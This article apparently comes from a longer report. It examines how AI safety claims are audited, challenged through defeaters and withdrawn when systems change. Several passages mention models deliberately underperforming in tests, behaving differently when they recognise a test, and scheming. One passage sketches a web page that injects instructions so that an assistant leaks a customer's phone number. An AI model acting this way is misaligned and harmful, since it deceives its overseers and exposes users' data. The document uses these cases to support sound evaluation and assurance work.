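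Srivastava keeps the test result, the status of the claim and the decision to release the system in separate records, so that a good result doesn't by itself authorize release. His rules forbid ordinary deployment while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, or if only the team that built the system has assessed the evidence. The system may still run under restrictions if a tested control outside the model blocks the harm. He warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system, because the tests behind it may have been poor.

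### Declared assumptions

The bounded claim lists two assumptions but doesn't justify them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to list the assumptions behind their safety tests and justify them to outside experts. They name three for tests of whether an existing model has dangerous capabilities:

- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
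- A model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous task that it stands in for.
- The testers brought out everything the model can do.

Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for predictions about future models, including that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. They think that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about the model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. By the same reasoning, if the assistant's developer couldn't show that version 3 behaves the same in tests as in real use, it could report what happened in March but not a failure rate for its customers.

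Some of these assumptions are easier to justify when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Testers can work with a version that has had no safety training, and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If skilled testers fail even with those advantages, most attackers probably will too. For a model that acts on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption that the tests revealed everything it can do. The model might deliberately underperform, or succeed in a way that no human would think of.

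Their proposal goes beyond disclosure: regulators would halt AI development if a developer's assumptions were inadequately justified, and they say that many of these assumptions can't be well justified at present. Applied strictly, the rule could stop much of the work on advanced AI immediately. Some people would welcome that, but the rule would also give developers a strong reason to exaggerate how well their assumptions are justified. A government could require the list of assumptions without the automatic halt, and readers would still learn what a claim depends on.

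### Audit cards and STREAM

Two reporting formats turn this advice into checklists. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured summary to accompany any evaluation of an AI system. The summary states the evaluators' justifications, assumptions and limitations. It also identifies the evaluators, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

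Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers or outside testers. Each kind of information got 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The average was 0.86. These are some of the results:

| Information | Reports with any | Reports with a comprehensive account |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 of 20 | 8 |
| Assumptions | 12 of 20 | 0 |
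| Access and resources | 7 of 20 | 0 |
| How evaluators were chosen and paid | 3 of 20 | 0 |

Most reports therefore stated some limits, but few readers could tell how much access the testers had or who was paying them. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

STREAM is a more detailed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its criteria cover the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty in the scores and how humans performed. They also cover what would disprove the developer's conclusion, as does the last row of the bounded claim.

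In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 criteria from STREAM. Eight of the criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met at best. No report met the other seven, which included full details of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify a conclusion.

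Individual tests did worse than this combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve a good deal just by copying each other.

The missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used a harder format, in which a model had to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores without human scores for comparison. Reed and colleagues added them and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though one human score came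 from a harder version of the test.

All three reports predate STREAM, so these results can't show whether the standard has improved reporting. The scoring also involved judgement, and McCaslin helped to create the standard as well as apply it. To limit bias, two people scored most tests independently, and the companies had a chance to object.

### How much an outside reviewer vouches for

A developer may fill in every field of a claim and still be wrong, so readers also need to know how thoroughly someone else checked it. Accountants have standard terms for this. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial accounts, distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance.

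For reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that a company's statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. Neither is a guarantee, and many readers wouldn't guess that "reasonable" is the stronger of the two.

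Suppose an accountant examines the statement that version 3 gave no harmful answer to the 300 requests. For limited assurance, she might interview the testers and check that the log contains 300 entries. For reasonable assurance, she might also check a large sample of the original answers against the grader's rule and make sure that nobody could have edited the log. If she did only the interviews, "nothing came to my attention" would be weak evidence, because she would have had little chance of finding a deleted answer. A press release saying "auditors confirmed our results" would overstate her conclusion.

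Even reasonable assurance would cover only this statement about the 300 answers, not whether the assistant is safe.

In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale specifically for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its four AI Assurance Levels depend heavily on what auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. The researchers describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of the most capable systems. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

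In the example, a level 1 auditor might accept the developer's word that the tested model is the one customers use, while a higher-level auditor would want to check. Readers could therefore tell from a published level which kinds of doubt remain. But a company might advertise "level 2" without naming the claims the auditors examined, much as some companies advertise "SOC 2 compliant".

The proposal has more than 40 authors, and not every author endorses all of it. Some are from METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI models, so some of the authors' organisations could gain from a larger market for audits.

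### Reviewing a claim through its defeaters

Checklists show whether a developer has filled in each field, but somebody also has to look for reasons why the claim might be false. Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases, requires this search for defeaters, partly to counter confirmation bias (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020). Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that some doubts will always remain, but they require the people writing a safety case to identify and examine those doubts and decide deliberately whether to accept them.

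Their main example is also a test without failures. They point out that almost any system will eventually have "passed N tests" if failures along the way don't count. The claim has to be that it passed N tests in a row, with no other failures. The same problem could affect the 300-request test. A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of a clean run. If the developer ran the test five times and published the best result, the chance of a clean result would be about 22%.

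Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. For evidence e and claim c, one measure they describe is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

A result near 1 means that the evidence strongly favours the claim, and a result near 0 means that the evidence hardly bears on it. In a simple case with two possible versions of the assistant, one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing all 300 requests, and one that fails 2% of the time has a chance of about 0.2%. The measure is then about 0.99, so the test separates the two very well. If the second version instead behaves as well as the first in tests but badly elsewhere, both have a 74% chance of passing and the measure is 0. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers, but the question is useful with either.

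*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types of defeater, which attack the evidence, the claim itself or the step from the evidence to the claim. In a review of the assistant, one of each might look like this.

The grader may have passed answers that begin with a warning and then give the harmful details. This defeater casts doubt on the evidence, and the developer can investigate it directly by asking two experts to read all 300 answers without seeing the grader's marks. If they find no harmful answers, the developer can reject the defeater and keep the experts' notes. If they find one, the claim of a rate below 1% becomes unresolved.

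A customer reports that version 3 gave a harmful answer to a request worded as chemistry homework. The developer tries 40 similar requests and gets 12 harmful answers. These answers contradict "the assistant is safe", but not the bounded claim if the list contains no such requests. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that when investigators uphold a defeater, the developer has to change the argument or the system. The developer could explicitly exclude homework requests from the claim, which would be honest but wouldn't protect anyone. It could also retrain the model, but would then need to test the new version.

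Version 3 may also have recognised the requests as a test, in which case its answers may not show how it behaves in real use. The developer can compare them with a sample from real conversations, but it may learn little, because few customers send requests like those on the list. It then has to record the remaining doubt, explain why it accepts that doubt, and name who made the decision. It shouldn't hide this in an appendix, because even a 5% chance that the test was misleading could matter more than the 1% limit.

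A separate team can also build a counter-case, a full argument that the claim is false. The team might try to show that version 3 gives harmful answers to more than 1 in 100 of the listed requests. Their job is easier than the original authors' because one strong defeater is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that a completely independent team may raise objections that have little to do with the original argument.

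Summarising such a review as a score can hide how serious the remaining doubts are. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that gives the number of resolved defeaters and the total, so the review above might score 2|3. But it doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could add 97 trivial objections, resolve them all and report 99|100, with the most serious doubt still open.

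The records behind the score are more useful than the score itself. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often poorly. The card they propose records who raised a doubt and how, which version it concerned, why the team accepted or dismissed it, and what risk remains. It also keeps rejected arguments, so that a reviewer a year later can judge whether the team was right to reject them.

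### A numerical target without a derivation

Recording a defeater doesn't resolve it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 exercise that used Assurance 2.0 to draft a safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty.

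This claim is much more specific than "could not cause severe harm", the undefined phrase in DeepMind's earlier case. The team divided its target of 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 20,000 for harm involving malicious people, 1 in 40,000 for the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. But in its own list of 18 defeaters, the team notes that the target has no derivation and no confidence assessment. It left this defeater open and rated its severity as moderate, although every smaller number comes from dividing that target.

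The division also has a problem at the next level, which splits harm from scheming between the robots' software and the agent's direct actions on RobotCorp's systems. The draft gives the entire 1 in 40,000 to the software and no number to direct actions, so any risk from direct actions could push the total over the limit. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't set these allocations yet.

A derivation would have to show why 1 in 10,000 is low enough for the people beside the robots. The company would then need to show that it had met the target. Testing alone couldn't do this, because 95% confidence would require about 30,000 three-month periods without unacceptable harm, or roughly 7,500 years. The case relies instead on controls such as physical limits on the robots and checks on the agent's code. But the team marked most of the evidence for the code checks "to be gathered", and it hasn't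 yet given a value for E, the share of harmful code that those checks must catch.

The missing confidence assessment could matter as much as the missing derivation. For arguments of this kind, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply together the confidence in each independent claim. If the finished case depended on 20 such claims, each held with 95% confidence, confidence in the whole case would be only 36%.

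Barrett and colleagues started with a decision about deployment. After finding serious defeaters, they changed it to a decision about whether to fund more controls and evidence, and they don't present the draft as proof that the agent is safe. A real company might have kept the original decision and published the 1 in 10,000 figure, which looks precise enough to have come from a calculation.

### Secrecy, access and the evidence so far

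A detailed account of how testers got dangerous biology answers out of a model could help someone else do the same. Barnett and Thiergart would therefore publish assumptions only where that is safe. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details and still get credit if a third party vouches for those details. Readers then have to trust the third party, so its independence matters more as the developer publishes less.

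That independence is often limited. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use unpublished information. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed publication of METR's 2026 review, though it didn't. Srivastava reserves his highest level of independence for outsiders who don't depend commercially on the outcome, so an auditor hoping for another contract may not qualify. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways to pay for audits.

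There is little evidence that any of these methods reduces inflated claims. The audit-card and STREAM studies measured what reports contained, not whether the reports' conclusions were justified. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two systems and left user studies for later. Bloomfield and Rushby had, by their own assessment, "some success" in using their ideas to train engineers and managers.

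The RobotCorp exercise comes closest to direct evidence, because the review led the team to narrow its claim. But the company was imaginary, nobody stood to lose money, and the participants included Bloomfield, who co-developed the method. DeepMind's scheming case is less encouraging, since it had already listed many of the reviewers' objections and kept its conclusion anyway.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether training reviewers to look for defeaters helps them find inflated claims. Researchers could insert such claims into a safety case and give it to two groups of reviewers, only one of them trained. If the trained group found more of the inflated claims without wrongly rejecting more of the sound ones, developers would have a better reason to spend time on the method.

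## Withdrawing or renewing claims when the system changes

A bounded claim that passes review can lose its support a week later if somebody gives the assistant a new tool or edits its instructions. To find out which claims a change affects, the developer needs a record of what each claim depends on. For the 300-request test, this record would list version 3 of the model, its settings, the request list, the grader and the system prompt (the instructions that the developer puts before every conversation). If an engineer edits the system prompt, the developer can search the record for it and find the test and every claim that relies on that test.

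The best time to write this record is during the test. Six months later, nobody may remember whether a safety filter was switched on.

### Evidence regression

Software engineers call it a regression when something that worked before a change stops working after it. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, apply this idea to the argument for a system's safety. Their method needs the existing assurance case, in which a main claim divides into smaller claims that end in evidence. It also needs formal descriptions of the system before and after the change, such as diagrams of its possible states. It then gives each claim, argument step and piece of evidence one of three labels:

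- "Reuse" means that it still holds after the change.
- "Revise" means that it no longer holds as it stands.
- "Recheck" means that the analysis can't tell.

The method first works down from the main claim, replacing the old description of the system with the new one wherever a claim refers to it and checking whether each argument step is still complete. Suppose engineers argued that a medical pump stops after every alarm because it stops after alarms A, B and C. If the new version also has an alarm D, the three smaller claims no longer cover every alarm, so the method marks the step "revise". If the new version has no alarm C, the method drops the claim about C as obsolete.

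This can be done automatically only for steps that engineers built from a formal template, which is a reusable argument whose logic somebody has already checked. A step written by hand is marked "recheck", along with everything beneath it, because a person first has to decide which parts are still relevant.

The method then works back up from the evidence. Evidence for a claim about an unchanged part gets "reuse". When the part has changed, the method compares the old and new versions if a suitable tool exists, and otherwise assigns "recheck". Each larger claim takes the worst label among its argument step and the claims below it. "Revise" is the worst label and "recheck" the next worst, so nine "reuse" labels and one "recheck" give "recheck".

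A main claim marked "revise" may still be true. For example, the pump may well stop after alarm D, but the case no longer gives a reason to believe that it will.

Murphy and colleagues tried this on a family of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. The pumps' optional features could be combined in 20 valid ways. The main claim was that a pump immediately stops giving the drug when an alarm goes off. The researchers then added a history of past infusions to the visual display, and a new option, with its own alarm, that lets users program an infusion.

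| Pumps | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing combinations without a display | all the evidence can be reused |
| Existing combinations with a display | one kind of evidence, an automated check of the pump's possible states, needs rechecking |
| New combinations with programmable infusion | no support yet |

A history screen seems unlikely to keep a pump running after an alarm, but the method still required a recheck because the researchers had no tool for comparing old and new versions for that kind of evidence. Erring toward rechecking is right, though it creates work. Meanwhile, the company could release the pumps in the first row.

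The researchers wrote this partial case themselves to demonstrate the method, and they say it still needs testing with engineers in industry. The pumps also contained no language model.

### An assistant gains web access

Suppose a shop uses version 3, and the developer makes two changes on the same day. The assistant can now read web pages, and a new system prompt tells it to answer more fully. The underlying model stays the same. The developer had made four claims:

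| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on | After the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server never approves a single refund above £500 | a proof about the server's code | the code, and every refund going through the server | survives, if the web tool can't make payments |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 of the listed requests get a harmful answer | the 300-request test | the model, system prompt, tools and grader | needs a new test |
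| The assistant can't give working instructions for a certain poison | skilled testers failed to get them | the model, its instructions and the tools it had | needs a new test |
| The assistant can't send customers' data outside the company | a network check found no outside connection | there being no outside connection | withdrawn |

The refund claim still holds because neither change affects the server. An engineer must also confirm that the web tool only reads pages, since an assistant that could log in to the payment company's website might issue refunds without using the server.

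The new system prompt might raise or lower the rate of harmful answers, and the old test can't show which. The March result is still true of the old setup, and the developer can keep reporting it with its date. The claim of a rate below 1% is unresolved for the new setup until somebody repeats the test.

The testers have to check the poison claim again with web access switched on. The model may have lacked one step of the instructions, which it can now look up.

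Repeating the old network check could not support the claim about customers' data, because the connection now exists. A malicious web page might contain instructions for the assistant to open an address that ends in a customer's phone number, and opening it would send the number to the page's owner. The developer could build and test a filter that allows only approved addresses, but a claim based on that filter would be a new one and would need its own argument.

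If a main claim rests on all four, it gets "revise" under Murphy and colleagues' rule. If only the system prompt had changed, the developer could have kept both the refund and data claims. The developer could therefore repeat the other two tests, release the new prompt, and hold back web access until the filter is ready.

The record should also list everywhere the company has published each claim, including sales pages and answers to customers' security questionnaires. Otherwise, the company might withdraw the data claim from the safety case but leave it on the shop's website.

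### Change triggers and expiry dates

A change trigger is an event after which the developer must review a claim. For the assistant, triggers could include a new model, a new tool, a new system prompt, a launch in another country, a serious incident, or the publication of an attack that works on similar models.

Some of these events happen without the developer's knowledge, for instance when a supplier updates the underlying model. The developer can ask the supplier for a version that won't change. It can also send the same few hundred requests every day and look for a shift in the answers, although such a small check would probably miss a rare new failure.

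An expiry date limits how long a claim can stand after a change that nobody noticed. The faster the evidence is likely to go out of date, the sooner the claim should expire. A claim about resisting attackers might need renewing every three months, since people keep inventing attacks. A proof about the refund server could last until somebody changes the code or the way refunds reach it.

A trigger can end the claim before its expiry date. If none does, the developer has to renew the claim with a fresh check, narrow it or drop it on that date. Moving the date from September to December without a new check would be scope creep, because the claim would then cover three more months without evidence.

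Triggers can also be too sensitive. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt is technically a change, but a team that has to repeat every test for it will soon look for ways around the rule. A short test for small edits is more realistic, as long as someone has decided in advance which edits count as small.

### Dynamic safety cases and safety performance indicators

A dynamic safety case is one that the developer keeps up to date as the system and its use change. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for managing such cases. Software would check parts of the argument against current information about the model, and people would revise the parts that no longer held. The paper applies this idea to a template for claims about hacking ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues,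 2026) builds on this work by linking claims to live measurements. It also proposes a registry of validated safety cases, so that oversight bodies could trace changes between versions of a case.

Cârlan and colleagues took part of their method from self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, uses safety performance indicators. Each is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the safety case for a car includes the claim that it stays at least 1.5 metres from cyclists, the indicator would be the number of times the car came closer. Once that number passes its limit, the claim is false or in serious doubt, even if no cyclist was hurt.

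Ordinary performance figures, such as average journey time or customer satisfaction, can get worse without contradicting any safety claim. So an AI developer may collect hundreds of measurements from real use and still have none that could refute the safety claims it has published.

For the shop's assistant, the developer might claim that the web tool opens only approved addresses. The indicator is the number of unapproved addresses in the tool's log, and the limit is zero. An indicator can also test an assumption. The 300 requests were in English, so the developer could track the share of harmful requests that arrive in other languages. If that share rose from 2% to 20%, the test result would still be correct, but it would apply to a smaller share of the harmful requests the assistant receives.

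Indicators can miss problems too. If staff review a random 1% of conversations and a certain failure happens ten times a week, they have about a 10% chance of seeing it each week.

### The Composable Assurance Framework

Software can do much of this checking if claims are machine-readable. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes a framework in which each safety claim is a small data record. The record contains the property's name, a description, the measure, the result, the evidence and the context, such as the dataset and software version. The evidence field includes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the file the claim is about. If someone swaps in a different model file, its hash won't match the one in the record, so a check will show that the old result belongs to a different file.

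Each record links to the records it depends on. When a dataset changes, the software follows those links and repeats the checks only for the affected parts of the system. A safety policy sets the results required for release, and the software blocks any version that doesn't meet them. For judgements that are hard to measure, such as an ethical review, Zhao would add a signed approval from a human expert.

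Zhao's abstract mentions a prototype, but the paper contains no measurements from one. It instead works through an example of a chatbot that looks up documents to answer questions. The chatbot starts with 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate, and the developer adds 2,000 rated 80% accurate. The software calculates a new rating without anyone checking the merged collection:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

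The 92% figure is a fair average over the documents, but it doesn't support a claim that the chatbot's answers are 92% accurate, because that depends on which documents customers ask about. If half the questions concern the new documents, the documents behind the answers are only 87.5% accurate on average, before counting any mistakes the chatbot makes.

Another of Zhao's rules can be wrong in a more serious way, by inflating a claim. For two models that vote on an answer, he suggests a cautious rule that gives the pair the lower of their two scores for resisting attacks. With scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the pair gets 0.6. Suppose, though, that the pair answers only when both models agree, and that they fail on different inputs. The first fails on 20% of inputs and the second on another 40%, so the pair succeeds on only 40%. The software would still automatically issue a claim of 0.6, with a fingerprint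 and a link to the evidence.

The last part of the example works much like a safety performance indicator. The policy requires a factual error rate below 3% in live use, and the software restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%. The rate starts at 2%, then rises to 5% in a sample of 1,000 answers. That result puts the true rate between roughly 3.7% and 6.5%, so the claim that it is below 3% is almost certainly false by then.

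It is less clear that restoring the previous version would help. Zhao attributes the rise to customers asking about subjects that the documents don't cover well. The older version would get the same questions, and its good results date from before customers' interests changed. If the software restored that version because of those results, it would be relying on an outdated claim.

### How Anthropic revised a risk rating

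Anthropic's 2026 system cards show how a developer revises a published claim. They rate each model's "alignment risk", the risk of catastrophic harm from the model acting against its developers' intentions.

| Date | Models | Rating | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | very low | corrected from "low" in the summary |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | very low | higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
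| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | very low | higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | low | less certainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |

The June entry was only a correction. Anthropic explained in the card's change log that the summary was changed to match the main text, which already rated the risk "very low". Someone who compared only the summaries might think the risk had fallen in June and risen again in September.

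In the September entry, Anthropic revised its assessment, writing that it now considered the risk "low rather than very low" because recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It referred readers to its August Risk Report for the discussion. The phrase "rather than very low" shows that Anthropic was using the same scale as before and that "low" is the worse rating, which wouldn't be obvious from "low risk" alone.

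Verbal risk ratings are still a coarse scale. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5 "very low" while stating that it posed more risk than earlier Sonnets. In February, Anthropic had rated Opus 4.6's overall risk "very low but not negligible" in a report on sabotage, a closely related but perhaps not identical risk. Opus 5 was still rated "very low" in July, despite the higher risk that thezvi quotes from its card. The label therefore stayed the same through at least one increase, and readers can't tell from the labels how large the step to "low" was.

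Anthropic attributed the September change to new information about how its models behave, rather than to anything specific to Fable 5.1. That matters for Opus 5, whose July rating Anthropic had supported partly by comparing the model with Fable 5. If confidence in the earlier assessments fell, the Opus 5 rating lost some support too, even though the model had not changed. A dependency record would mark the rating for rechecking, and a customer with a saved copy of the July card would need to be told.

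Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. A customer can't assume that Fable 5.1's rating applies to Opus 5.5, and should take the rating and the reasons for it from Opus 5.5's card.

### What automatic checks can miss

A record of dependencies can include only those that somebody thought of. Murphy and colleagues assume that general statements, such as "this analysis tool gives correct results", don't depend on the system and so never need rechecking. "The grader recognises harmful answers" looks like such a statement, but the developer checked the grader on answers the shop's assistant wrote under the old system prompt. If the new prompt produces longer answers with the harmful part near the end, the grader may miss it, and the record would still mark the grader "reuse".

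A change to a language model also rarely affects only one behaviour. Engineers could tell which pumps the new display affected because each part of the pump's description was labelled with the features that used it, but nobody can label a language model's weights this way. Training a model to write better code may change how it responds to requests about poison, so every claim about its behaviour needs at least a recheck after new training. The method therefore saves little work on those claims, but it remains useful for claims about servers, permissions and filters outside the model, and for changes that don't alter the weights.

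Two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The shop's new system prompt might be safe without web access, and web access might be safe with the old prompt, but the new prompt encourages full answers, which could make the assistant more willing to follow instructions it finds on a web page. The developer therefore has to test the combination that customers will use.

None of this repairs an argument that was weak from the start. Murphy and colleagues prove that a "reuse" label on the main claim is correct if the original case was sound, and Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the first argument has to be right. If the 300 requests were 30 requests in ten wordings each, a scheduled repeat would give the developer another clean result with a new date, but the evidence would be no stronger.

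Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4.8 illustrates the risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* says that the company wrote no new Risk Report because Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview, and that the new model therefore inherited the older one's risk profile. The paper doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. But the system card also reported that the model had become worse at resisting attacks while using a computer, which comparing capabilities alone wouldn't reveal. Any flaw in the assessment of Mythos Preview would also have carried over to Opus 4.8.

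A developer can limit this by having someone outside the original team periodically rebuild the argument, say at every third renewal, without starting from the old conclusion. This takes far more work than an automatic check, so it makes most sense for the claims whose failure would do the most harm.
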